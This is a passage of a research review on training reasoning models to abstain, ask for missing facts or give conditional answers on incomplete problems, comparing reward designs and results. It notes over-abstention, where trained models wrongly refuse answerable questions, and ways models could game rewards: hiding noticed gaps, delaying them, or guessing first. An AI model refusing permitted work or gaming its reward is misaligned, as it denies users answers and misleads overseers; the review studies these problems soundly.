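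Judge-Then-Solve saves a lot of computation. On incomplete prompts, the average response shrank from 2,606 tokens to 349 for DeepSeek and from 2,839 to 343 for Qwen. On answerable questions, it shrank by at least half.

Plain reinforcement learning on incomplete problems didn't seem to harm performance on difficult mathematics. On 450 olympiad-level problems with eight attempts each, Qwen solved two more than before and DeepSeek five more. Qwen's responses also became a fifth shorter. Gu and colleagues report this test only for plain reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the judgement block would cause wrong refusals on problems this hard.

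### Rewarding a model for stopping once it notices

A model can also learn to abstain sooner after noticing a gap in the task, without giving a verdict at the start. In September 2026, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues proposed a reward for this in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. It lets the model notice the gap at any point but penalises any reasoning that follows.

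They first tested people, recruiting 126 participants online and analysing the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw six questions from a pool of 24, half of them maths problems and half common-sense questions. They pressed a button for "answerable" or "not definitively answerable", then typed the answer or what was missing. Participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though on maths they were better at recognising answerable ones. Participants took about as long on both kinds, but there were too few trials to rule out a difference of up to about 20%.

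The reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants, even though their prompt stated that information might be missing and instructed them to stop as soon as they detected a gap. Their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although the gap typically appeared in the first quarter of it. People and models also filled gaps differently. A participant might answer "Who is the prime minister?" by naming the one in their own country, while models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as the size of a typical campus.

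The new reward, called SURE, splits the reasoning into n sentences and uses a judge model to find the first one, number k, that mentions missing information. The total is

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n,

where a is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. If the judge finds no such sentence in the first 1,000 tokens, the last term is zero. On an incomplete prompt, this gives:

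| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Notices at sentence 5, stops and abstains | 1 |
| Notices at sentence 5, abstains after 20 sentences | 0.625 |
| Never notices and invents an answer | 0.5 |
| Notices at sentence 5, invents an answer after 20 sentences | 0.125 |

A response that mentions a gap and then ignores it scores worse than one that never mentions it. This penalty might teach a model to act on the gaps it notices, but it could also teach it to leave them unmentioned. A model could also reduce the penalty by mentioning the gap later. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for such delays and found that the first mention stayed in about the same place in three small models and moved earlier in a larger one.

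False alarms are also a problem. If a model wrongly suspects a gap at sentence 5 of an answerable question and could finish in 20 sentences, continuing is better than abstaining only if its chance of being right is above 75%. By contrast, Judge-Then-Solve discourages abstaining on answerable questions by deducting a point for it.

The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a set of questions, about 60% of them unanswerable. They compared SURE with a right-or-wrong reward that also credits correct abstention, and with the same reward plus a penalty for every token beyond a set length. The table's two percentage columns cover the 4-billion-parameter models on *AbstentionBench*, excluding its subjective and false-premise questions. The token counts cover all four models and include incomplete grade-school maths problems.

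| Reward | Abstained when unanswerable | Right when answerable | Tokens of reasoning when unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69% | 72% | 1,261 |
| Right or wrong | 85% | 69% | 1,170 |
| Right or wrong, with length penalty | 84% | 64% | 243 |
| SURE | 77% | 72% | 591 |

SURE raised abstention without lowering accuracy on answerable questions, and it halved the amount of reasoning. However, both simpler rewards raised abstention about twice as much. On grade-school maths, the right-or-wrong reward also beat SURE on answerable accuracy for all four models and on abstention for three of them, although one of those differences was tiny. Rewarding efficient reasoning clearly made reasoning more efficient, but there is only weak evidence that it improves abstention more than an ordinary reward does, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

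Over-abstention was still high. The SURE version of Qwen3-4B wrongly abstained on 18% of answerable held-out questions. A method from Liu and colleagues, which uses a probe to detect a gap and then interrupts the reasoning, abstained wrongly on 33%.

Stopping the reasoning early is not enough by itself. When that method interrupts the reasoning, it normally also instructs the model to make no assumptions and to say "I don't know" if information is missing. With both, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on Synthetic Unanswerable Math rose from 47% to 75%. When Liu and colleagues cut the reasoning short without the instruction, invented answers rose from 17% to 30%.

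### Gaps that appear only during solving

Judging answerability first works well for the pizza problem, where quickly listing the facts reveals the gap. It works less well when finding the gap requires most of the work of solving the problem. In *TreeCut*'s chains of food prices, nothing looks wrong until someone traces the path from the sandwich back to a known price. GPT-4o did worst in Ouyang's tests when the missing link was near the middle of that path.

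Contradictions can be even harder to spot. If Olivia had scored 30 under the original rule, a check of the given numbers would show none missing. The contradiction appears only on trying to solve 7n = 50, which has no whole-number solution. By then, a model trained with Judge-Then-Solve would already have said "answerable", and its training would have taught it to give a number anyway.

There is some direct evidence that judgements improve as a model works. Liu and colleagues' probes became steadily better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable problems as the reasoning went on, and most were over 80% accurate by the end. Part of this improvement may be statistical, because the prediction averages all the readings so far, and an average of noisy readings becomes more reliable as their number grows.

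In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked models, both before and after they solved a problem, how likely they were to answer it correctly. In mathematics, the ratings of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked right answers above wrong ones 61% of the time before solving and 77% afterwards. On logic questions, their earlier ratings were better. Open models' ratings in mathematics improved only slightly after solving. All the questions were complete, so Kale tested how well models predict their own success, which is only indirectly related to spotting a missing fact.

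On the other hand, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models usually notice gaps early, and most of the gaps in Gu and colleagues' tests are probably easy to see. For example, the *AbstentionBench* science and maths questions keep only their final sentence. Even so, Qwen noticed only 73% of them after training, the same share as with a prompt. Judging answerability early made Qwen abstain when it noticed a gap but did little to help it notice gaps.

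SURE penalises late discoveries less than Judge-Then-Solve does. A model that first identifies the gap at sentence 18 of 20 and then abstains earns 0.95, almost the full reward. Judge-Then-Solve could do the same by letting the model revise its verdict after attempting a solution, and by giving a late but correct abstention more than the 2 points an invented answer now receives. Problems like Ouyang's would test this change well, because the program controls how far into the solution a model must get before it reaches the gap.

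## Asking for the missing fact

A model trained with Judge-Then-Solve stops when it judges a prompt incomplete, so the user has to supply the missing fact and start again. Two papers from April 2026 try to train models to ask for that fact. *Abstain-R1*, by Skylar Zhai and two colleagues at the University of Minnesota, rewards a model for naming what is missing. *Pause or Fabricate?*, by Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), introduces GRIL (Grounded Reasoning via Interactive Reinforcement Learning), which trains models in short conversations. If the model pauses, it receives the missing fact and can then solve the problem. Untrained models rarely ask for anything, so both methods have to create the behaviour before they can improve it.

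### Checking an explanation against a reference

One problem in *Abstain-R1* gives a positive number x with cos(arctan x) = x and asks for x² + y, but never defines y. The equation reduces to x⁴ + x² = 1, so x² is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, and the answer can only be given as about 0.62 + y. The paper contrasts three responses. The first sets y equal to x² and gives √5 − 1. The second abstains, but its clarifying question is whether the equation has a unique positive solution, which it does. The third, and best, abstains and points out that y is undefined. A reward based only on abstaining would score the last two the same, although only the third response helps the user fix the problem.

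To tell them apart, Zhai and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, write a reference statement of what was wrong with each unanswerable training problem from Synthetic Unanswerable Math. During training, a small judge model called the verifier compares the trained model's explanation with this reference. The verifier's prompt is written as an exam question about the main reason the problem is unanswerable, with the reference as the correct answer, so the verifier only has to grade the explanation as correct or incorrect.

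These are the rewards, leaving out a further point for following the required format:

| Final reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | none exists |
| Any other definite answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", and the explanation matches the reference | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with any other explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

The reward makes abstaining more attractive to a model that can say what is missing. Let s be the probability that the question is answerable, c the model's chance of solving it if so, and g the average reward for abstaining if it is unanswerable. Answering earns sc and abstaining earns (1 − s)g − s, so answering is better when

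s > g / (1 + c + g).

When c = 0.9, a model that can always name the gap (g = 1) should abstain once it is 66% sure that something is missing, as under Judge-Then-Solve. If the model can never name the gap (g = 0.3), it should wait until it is 86% sure. The higher threshold seems right, because a vague suspicion that a problem has no answer is often a sign that the problem is hard.

In practice the difference was much smaller, because the verifier was strict. Zhai and colleagues compared its verdicts on 174 explanations with those of o4-mini, a stronger model used for the final tests. The verifier accepted only 59 of the 153 explanations that o4-mini accepted, and 2 of the 21 that o4-mini rejected. At those rates a good explanation would earn about 0.57 on average and a bad one about 0.37, instead of 1 and 0.3. The researchers preferred a strict verifier because it is harder to fool, but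 it also makes the difference between good and bad explanations harder for the model to learn.

o4-mini has been checked against people. Two annotators labelled 100 explanations as reasonable or not, and their agreed labels matched o4-mini's on 86. When the two differed, o4-mini was usually the harsher judge, so the test scores probably understate the quality of the explanations a little. A bigger worry is the references themselves. Some of the edited problems in Synthetic Unanswerable Math still have an answer, and for those the reference names a gap that isn't there.

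### What the two training stages contribute

Training started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. In the first stage, it was trained to imitate about 4,600 responses that DeepSeek-V3 had written to questions from twelve parts of *AbstentionBench*. When a question was unanswerable, DeepSeek-V3 abstained and then asked for the missing information or explained what was wrong. The second stage was 100 steps of GRPO on the mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable, and took about 20 GPU-hours.

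The main test, Abstain-Test, has around 2,900 questions from the same parts of *AbstentionBench* and from the test set of Synthetic Unanswerable Math. The table gives percentages. All rows except the last are versions of the 3B model.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
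| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Imitation only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Both stages, no reward for the explanation | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Both stages (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Abstain-R1 identified what was missing in more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, though DeepSeek-R1 had no special training for this. When the models did abstain, DeepSeek-R1's explanations were correct more often, at 89% compared with 81% for Abstain-R1.

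Without the imitation stage, the model abstained almost as often, but only 13% of its abstentions came with a correct explanation. This is likely with a strict verifier, because explanations pass too rarely to be reinforced, while "I don't know" still earns a reward of 0.3. Removing reinforcement learning lowered both abstention and correct explanations, but 71% of the model's abstentions were explained correctly.

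The model learned to explain mostly by imitation. The paper's main idea, an extra reward for correct explanations, raised the share of well-explained abstentions only from 78% to 81%. I would not read this as evidence against checking explanations in general, because the verifier's reward differed so little between correct and incorrect explanations.

Five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, brought the untrained model most of the way to Abstain-R1's performance. With the same examples, a 32B model from the same family identified the missing information in 60.1% of unanswerable questions, more than Abstain-R1, and solved 70.8% of the answerable ones.

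After Zhai and colleagues trained a model on both answerable and unanswerable questions, it solved 57.2% of the answerable ones. When they left the unanswerable questions out of training, the model solved 67.5% of the answerable questions and abstained on 0.5% of them, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about ten points. They conclude that their training preserves performance on answerable questions because the untrained model solved only 48.8%, but practice on mathematics improves accuracy anyway.

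The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions mattered a great deal. Without it, the model abstained on 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also on 36.2% of answerable ones. Penalties of 0.5 and 1 gave similar results to each other.

The fuller results in *Abstain-R1* also show a large difference between subjects that the averages hide. In mathematics, the trained model abstained on 68.6% of unanswerable questions and only 0.4% of answerable ones. On world knowledge, it abstained on 58.5% of unanswerable questions and 39.0% of answerable ones, the latter up from 21.5%. All the reinforcement learning used mathematics problems, so the tendency to abstain seems to have transferred to other subjects more readily than the ability to tell when abstaining is appropriate.

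The other two tests provide less evidence about missing information. Abstain-QA consists of multiple-choice questions on Carnatic music (a South Indian classical tradition), academic subjects and general facts. Abstention when warranted rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, over-abstention rose from 15.3% to 16.8%, and accuracy barely changed. On SelfAware's unanswerable questions, abstention rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but like Shi and colleagues, the researchers give no result for the answerable ones.

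### A conversation with one sentence missing

Abstain-R1 never receives a reply to its explanation. GRIL continues the conversation, so its reward can depend on whether the model eventually solves the problem.

To make a problem incomplete, Qiu and colleagues delete a random sentence that contains a number and ask a language model whether the problem is still solvable. If it isn't, they keep the shortened problem together with the deleted sentence. Half of the training problems are incomplete.

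In one incomplete problem, the task is to divide an unspecified integer by 3 and by 5 and add the two remainders. The deleted sentence gives the integer's remainder when divided by 15, which is 7. Before training, the model added up every possible remainder and answered 15, although they add up to 13. The program running the conversation replied that this was incorrect and asked it to try again, and the model gave the same answer three more times. After training, it wrote "insufficient information" on the first turn. The program then supplied the deleted sentence, and the model worked out that 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 2, which add up to 3.

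A conversation has at most four turns. For an incomplete problem, the reward is

0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × a,

where n is the number of turns the model wasted before pausing, and a is 1 if it then solves the problem and 0 otherwise. If it never pauses, it earns nothing. For a complete problem, a right answer earns 1 and a needless pause loses 2. This gives:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incomplete: pauses at once, then solves it | 1 |
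| Incomplete: guesses once, pauses, then solves it | 0.85 |
| Incomplete: guesses twice, pauses, then solves it | 0.775 |
| Incomplete: pauses at once, then gets it wrong | 0.3 |
| Incomplete: guesses on every turn | 0 |
| Complete: answers correctly | 1 |
| Complete: pauses, then answers correctly | −1 |

Oddly, these weights favour guessing first unless the model is at least 93% sure that a sentence is missing. In the published pseudocode, any answer to a complete problem ends the conversation, whether right or wrong. An invitation to try again therefore reveals that the problem was incomplete, and a model that has guessed can still pause on the next turn. Guessing first on an incomplete problem loses only 0.15, while pausing on a complete one loses 2. If p is the probability that a sentence is missing, pausing first is better only when 0.15p > 2(1 − p), or p > 0.93.

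Real users often can't tell that an invented answer is wrong, so the model may not get a second chance. Training would match this situation better if a guess on an incomplete problem ended the conversation with no reward. For a model that solves 90% of complete problems, the same weights would then favour pausing from about 68%.

### Detection, solving and unhelpful replies

Qiu and colleagues tested GRIL on 865 grade-school problems, each with a sentence deleted. Each cell shows the percentage of problems the model recognised as incomplete, followed by the percentage it went on to solve.

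| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5 / 2 | 28 / 21 | 24 / 16 | 53 / 41 |
| Prompting | 46 / 21 | 82 / 55 | 79 / 45 | 89 / 67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65 / 32 | 90 / 63 | 82 / 48 | 93 / 64 |
| GRIL | 91 / 62 | 88 / 74 | 85 / 52 | 97 / 73 |

The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to check before solving. The fine-tuned models imitated conversations that GPT-4o mini had written. All four models solved the most problems with GRIL, but its advantage in recognising incomplete problems was large only for the 1.5B model. With GRIL, the 3B model recognised slightly fewer incomplete problems than its fine-tuned counterpart but solved more overall, because it solved 84% of those it recognised, compared with 69%.

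Part of that advantage probably comes from better mathematics. On ordinary grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 69.7% for the 1.5B model and from 77.1% to 83.7% for the 3B model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that learning to check for missing information makes a model reason more carefully. A simpler explanation is that half of the training consisted of ordinary problems with a reward for solving them. In another experiment, they supplied the deleted sentence even when the model had failed to notice the gap. The 1.5B model's success in those cases rose from 37% to 48%, an improvement that can't come from noticing gaps. A comparison with a model trained by reinforcement learning on complete problems alone would have separated the two effects.

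Detection rates also vary between training runs. What appears to be the same 1.5B configuration has rates of 90.8%, 93.6% and 95.5% in different parts of the paper, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

Two further tests made the simulated user less helpful. In one, the user mixed the missing sentence with irrelevant chat. The trained 1.5B model still solved 47.2% of the problems, compared with 12.8% before training, and the 3B model solved 69.7%, compared with 51.4%. The irrelevant chat lowered the smaller trained model's score by about 14 points and the larger one's by about 4. In the other test, the user replied with phrases such as "I don't know", and success seems to have meant stopping without inventing the fact. The 1.5B model improved from 62.5% to 86.7%, but the 3B model only from 89.1% to 89.5%. Both tests cover obviously unhelpful replies. A user who confidently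 gives a wrong number would be harder to handle, because the reply might not look suspicious.

### Pausing is not the same as asking

GRIL's paper describes the model as requesting clarification, but the model only has to write "insufficient information" in its answer. The program then supplies the deleted sentence, whatever the model's reason for pausing. If the scoring rule were missing from Olivia's contest and the model thought it needed to know how many other students took part, it would write the same phrase, receive the scoring rule, answer seven and earn the full reward. Under Abstain-R1's rules, the same mistake would earn 0.3.

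The phrase would leave a real user wondering what to add. The model may well identify the right gap in its reasoning, as it does in the paper's examples, but the reward does not depend on this. GRIL trains a model to recognise that something is missing and to use the fact once it arrives. Abstain-R1 trains it to say what is missing, but gives it no practice in using a reply. Tong and colleagues also give no such practice, since they score a clarifying question as a single piece of text and never answer it.

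An earlier method combines the two more closely. In *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the user. This simulated user could see the original problem but had to reply only with the information the trained model requested, or with "None" if the problem didn't contain it, so a question about the number of students would not reveal the scoring rule. The trained model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, a bonus of 0.5 for asking any question about an incomplete problem, and a penalty of 0.5 for asking a needless question.

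After imitation and reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B asked a question on 97.0% of incomplete grade-school problems and solved 74.0% of them. Before training, both figures were below 1%. When Wang and colleagues added distracting details to the problems, the model still asked on 93.0% but solved only 41.1%. It solved 85.8% of ordinary problems, so it might have solved around 80% in both tests if its questions had always obtained the missing fact.

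The shortfall on the distracting problems suggests that the model often asked about the wrong thing, though the test design inflates the shortfall. The researchers removed incomplete problems that DeepSeek-V3 solved too easily after asking, and some distractions may make a problem inconsistent. In their example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, "but only to 30 of her friends". If each friend bought one clip in April, she sold 24 in May, too few for 30 buyers.

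Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in untrained models, which struggled to choose the right question even for problems they could solve when no information was missing. Measuring how often a model asks will not reveal this weakness. The obvious next step would be to run GRIL's conversations with a user who supplies the missing sentence only when the model names the right gap, and to drop any bonus for asking about something else.

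### How much a question costs the user

Needless questions matter more outside these tests, because half of the prompts in GRIL's training are incomplete, while most real prompts are presumably complete. On an evenly mixed test, the 1.5B model caught 86.1% of incomplete problems, and 96.1% of its pauses were on incomplete problems. It therefore paused on about 3.5% of complete problems. If only 50 of 1,000 prompts lacked a fact, it would pause usefully about 43 times and needlessly about 33. For the 3B model, the figures would be about 44 and 16.

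Wang and colleagues used a much smaller penalty. Their trained Qwen3-1.7B asked needless questions on 5.9% of ordinary problems, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters did so on 12.6%. The tests differ too much to attribute the results to the penalty alone, but a developer could adjust the penalty to match how many incomplete prompts users send.

A relevant question can also waste the user's time. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with software agents that try to fix bugs reported by users. They used GPT-5 to remove information from real bug reports, which lowered the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Models then asked questions before the agent started work, and GPT-5, with access to the full report, answered as the user.

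Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly because the extra replies added irrelevant material for the agent to read. Some questions were about things a user would be unlikely to know, such as the internal state of a cache manager. Users could more plausibly answer questions about what they had seen, such as the address in an error message. Error messages and similar details also seemed to help the agent most, although the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

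Vijayvargiya and colleagues used both findings to train a model with 8 billion parameters, rewarding it more for questions that were likely to matter and that users could answer. The agent fixed 36.8% of bugs with either this model's questions or GPT-5's, but this model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The number of questions is a better measure of the burden on users than a penalty for needless questions alone, but it treats every question as equally tiresome. The simulated user also never loses patience, so the results can't show when a real user would give up.

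### Small models and deleted sentences

All of GRIL's models have 3 billion parameters or fewer. GRIL raised success by 41 points over prompting for the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model but by only 6 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which already responded well to the prompt. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it recognised no more incomplete problems than prompting did but solved 5 to 6 points more. Larger models might gain even less. However, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen3-8B's success from 45%, with a basic instruction to ask, to 86%.

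The 0.6B model's solve rate was only 4 points higher with GRIL than with fine-tuning, and its responses were about 50% longer. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models below about a billion parameters need more text to explain what information is missing and process the reply.

The way researchers make the problems limits what models can learn from them. In GRIL, the missing fact is always a sentence with a number in it, and one reply always restores the whole problem, so a model might learn only to notice when a story is missing a sentence. There is some evidence of broader learning. GRIL raised detection from 45% to 72% on Fan and colleagues' grade-school problems, which lack a single number, though this is well below the 91% that the 1.5B model reached on GRIL's own test. Qiu and colleagues also report gains on general-knowledge and common-sense questions, but they used the same deletion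 method to make those incomplete, so the kind of gap was the same.

Real users also leave out preferences, which the deleted sentences don't record. In the study of research queries by Wen, Dong and colleagues, a third of the incomplete first queries lacked a preference about the answer, and the user may not have formed one yet. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that in open-ended tasks the missing premise is often a goal or a trade-off with no single correct value. Asking users to choose between two options helps little if they don't know what each would lead to. The model would then do better to work out both.

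## Rewarding conditional answers

When the problem about Olivia's contest omits the scoring rule, the formula (29 + 10q)/(p + q) contains everything the remaining facts imply. The rewards described so far don't encourage such a conditional answer. Synthetic Unanswerable Math gives it 0, and Judge-Then-Solve gives it the same score as an invented number. Ask-Condition-Abstain Reinforcement Learning, which Tong and colleagues published in August 2026, scores conditional answers above abstentions and below clarifying questions.

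### Breaking a problem on purpose

Tong and colleagues start from complete problems in DeepScaleR, the collection behind Synthetic Unanswerable Math. A language model breaks each problem in four steps, which for Olivia's contest would look roughly like this:

1. The model separates the conditions from the question and turns a worked solution into a graph. The conditions are the ten problems, the 5 points for a right answer, the 2 points off for a wrong one and the score of 29. Arrows lead from them to the intermediate results (10 − n wrong answers, then 5n − 2(10 − n) = 29) and on to n = 7.
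2. It picks a condition on the path to the answer and breaks it, here by deleting the point values.
3. It rewrites the problem as fluent text, in which right answers add points and wrong answers subtract them.
4. It checks that the original solution made sense and that the new version no longer has a unique answer. If either check fails, the problem is dropped.

The graph is used to ensure that the edit removes something the answer depends on. Olivia's name is not on any path to the answer, so the answer would be the same without it.

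The researchers made 120,000 training problems this way, each with a note of what the edit changed. They built the Missing-Premise Benchmark from a separate pool. It has 274 broken problems in mathematics, logic and everyday situations. Three experts checked them.

Some of the edits are harder to spot than a deleted number. One problem defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n and asks for the result of applying this operation twice, starting with 11. The factors of 11 add up to 12 and those of 12 add up to 28, so the answer is 28. The edited version defines [n] only for n below 10, which leaves [11] undefined.

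At least one published example looks answerable despite the checks. The original problem is to count the pairs of positive integers (b, c) for which neither of two quadratic equations has two distinct real solutions. The edit replaces c with z in both equations, so c can take any value. It also adds a statement that the condition holds, so at least one b works and there are infinitely many pairs. Another edit removes the numbers of black and white tiles from a problem about their ratio and adds an instruction to answer with a number. A conditional answer would break that instruction.

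### Five levels of reward

During training, a judge model sorts each reply to an incomplete problem into one of five categories, and the category alone sets the reward. The benchmark uses the same categories but a different scoring scale.

| Reply | Reward in training | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 1.0 | 100 |
| Conditional answer | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstention | 0.3 | 50 |
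| Stated assumption | −0.3 | 25 |
| Fabricated premise | −1.0 | 0 |

Tong and colleagues reward asking most because it does the most to obtain the missing fact. A conditional answer comes next because it states what is unknown and keeps the useful part of the reasoning. Abstention is a safe fallback, but they keep its reward low so that the model doesn't simply refuse when it could say more. The two remaining replies give a definite answer that the prompt doesn't support, and the one that admits this receives a smaller penalty. The researchers chose the reward values to express this order and did not fit them to data.

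The reward depends only on the category, so a wrong formula earns the same 0.6 as the right one. The pipeline records what it removed, which could have supported a stricter check like the one in *Abstain-R1*, but the reward as defined doesn't use that record.

The reward also gives a model good reason to suspect a gap. Suppose that on answerable problems a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, as in ordinary training. Let s be the probability that a problem is answerable and c the model's chance of solving it if so. Answering earns sc − (1 − s) on average and asking earns 1 − s, so asking is better when

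s < 2 / (2 + c).

For c = 0.9 this means s below 0.69, so the model should ask once its estimated probability that something is missing exceeds 31%. Under Judge-Then-Solve the threshold is 66%.

### Results for three models

Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the five-level reward with ordinary training on complete problems and with the Synthetic Unanswerable Math recipe, which rewards only "I don't know" on incomplete problems. The "I don't know" and five-level runs used the same incomplete problems, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward. Each cell gives the results for Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Llama, in that order. SUM is the Synthetic Unanswerable Math test set. Both SUM and UMWP are scored here on the five-level scale.

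| Training | Missing-Premise Benchmark | UMWP | SUM | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 / 29.2 / 3.3 | 34 / 44 / 12 | 21 / 28 / 5 | 83.7 / 88.0 / 80.4 | 37 / 43 / 8 |
| Complete problems only | 8.7 / 5.3 / 6.2 | 9 / 10 / 25 | 9 / 6 / 7 | 93.9 / 94.8 / 84.2 | 65 / 69 / 3 |
| "I don't know" | 48.7 / 49.4 / 51.3 | 46 / 53 / 55 | 43 / 42 / 45 | 88.0 / 89.7 / 83.3 | 63 / 67 / 4 |
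| Five-level reward | 51.7 / 57.2 / 53.6 | 52 / 57 / 55 | 47 / 47 / 52 | 91.5 / 90.6 / 81.4 | 64 / 70 / 4 |

For every model, the five-level reward gave the highest score on all three tests of incomplete problems. This included Llama, which was trained without the imitation stage that the Qwen models had.

The drop in accuracy on answerable questions was modest. Compared with training on complete problems only, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on GSM8K and by 1 or 2 points on MATH-500, a harder test. On AIME, a contest of 30 problems that the models attempted eight times, the 8B model's scores under the two kinds of training differed by one correct answer in 240 attempts. Tong and colleagues also tested the 8B model on LiveBench, a broad test of ability, where its average stayed at 59.0, and on SciBench, a set of university science problems, where its average fell from 56.0 to 53.7.

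Scores fell most on GSM8K, which is odd because it is the easiest of the maths tests. Its everyday stories resemble the rewritten problems more than contest questions do, so a likely cause is that the trained models asked or abstained on questions they could have answered. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, which would show whether the explanation is right.

### How much better than always abstaining?

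A model that answered every benchmark problem with "this cannot be determined" would score 50. The 8B model scored 51.73. Neighbouring categories are 25 points apart, so over 274 problems its lead is equivalent to 19 replies moving up one category. The equivalent figure is 79 replies for the 14B model and 39 for Llama. On SUM, both Qwen models scored below constant abstention.

This doesn't mean the models mostly abstained. A model that asked a question half the time and invented a premise the other half would also score 50, but users would have a very different experience with it. Results for models like these should give the share of responses in each of the benchmark's five categories, which is more informative than the average.

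The benchmark also cannot detect over-abstention, because every problem in it is incomplete. Models trained on "I don't know" scored about 50, as expected. The fairest measure of the new reward is how far models trained with it outscored these, which was 3 points for the 8B model, 8 for the 14B model and 2 for Llama. For the 8B model, that is equivalent to 33 replies moving up one category. The 14B result is good evidence that the reward moved some replies beyond plain refusal. The other two gains are small enough that another training run might give a different result.

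Models without this training did much worse than constant abstention. Of these, GPT-5 scored highest, at 20.1, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.2. The paper breaks these scores down by type of edit, but those numbers can't be on the same scale as the totals, because GPT-5's score for every type is below its overall score, which is impossible for an average.

Tong and colleagues conclude that prompting is not enough, though they allow that stronger prompts might work. With a prompt that encourages it to express uncertainty in words, the 8B model scored only 9.6 on the benchmark. But another of their results suggests that a different prompt would have done far better. After training on complete problems only, the 8B model scored 8.8 on UMWP, so at most 18% of its replies can have been abstentions or anything better. When the researchers added the sentence telling it to write "I don't know" if it did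 not know, it abstained on 74%. On SUM, the same sentence brought abstention to 52%. The five-level reward raised these rates to 91% and 85%, so training still helped, but one sentence accounts for much of the improvement in plain abstention.

Another reason for caution is that a GPT-based judge applies the same rubric in training and in the test. A model that learned which phrases this kind of judge accepts as a clarifying question would do well on both. Tong and colleagues write that keeping the test problems separate prevents the model from having seen them, but that future work should use independent scoring and more human judges. They advise readers to treat the lead over "I don't know" training as a gain under their own rubric. They also concede that problems broken by a pipeline may not resemble the messier gaps in real requests, and that a clarifying question leaves the problem unresolved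 if nobody answers it.

### Which problems, and how many

The source of the incomplete problems strongly affected the benchmark score. With the same amount of data, the 8B model scored 15.4 after training on TreeCut-style problems, 47.4 with SUM and 51.7 with the new pipeline. The TreeCut score is lower than the model's score before reinforcement learning. AIME accuracy was 67.5% with TreeCut, 59.6% with SUM and 64.2% with the new pipeline, so the new problems also harmed performance on contest mathematics less than SUM did.

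However, the benchmark comes from the same pipeline as the top-scoring data, with the same kinds of edit and probably a similar style, so familiarity alone might explain that data's four-point lead over SUM. Comparing the sources on UMWP would have been better, because people wrote those problems.

Tong and colleagues also varied the share of incomplete problems, in shorter runs of 100 steps on 10,000 problems:

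| Incomplete problems | Benchmark score | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

They chose 30% as a compromise. Going from 30% to 50% raised the benchmark score by nine points but lowered accuracy on both maths tests by eight. A model that always abstains scores 50 on the benchmark, so much of that rise could come from the model abstaining more readily. The loss on GSM8K also suggests this.

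During training, abstention appeared first and spread quickly. Conditional answers and clarifying questions increased later and more slowly, replacing some of the abstentions. The reward sizes may partly explain this. A model that stops inventing a premise and abstains gains 1.3, while moving from abstention to a conditional answer gains only 0.3 more, and moving from abstention to a question gains 0.7. Abstaining is also much easier, since the model doesn't have to work out which fact is missing. A short training run could therefore produce a model that mostly says "I don't know", even with a five-level reward.

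### Giving questions a price

Tong and colleagues say that a model should abstain when it can neither ask usefully nor give an informative formula. Their reward doesn't teach this, because asking earns 1.0 on every incomplete problem, whether or not anyone could answer the question. The best policy on these problems is therefore to ask every time, and a model trained for long enough should stop giving conditional answers. The trained model still gives some, which suggests that training ended before it had fully learned to ask instead.

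A reward that makes the model pay for each question avoids this. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant to choose between a single answer, a list covering several readings, and a question. The reward for a conversation is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer),

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The prompt states α and β, so one model can learn to behave differently for a driver using a voice assistant and for someone reading at a desk.

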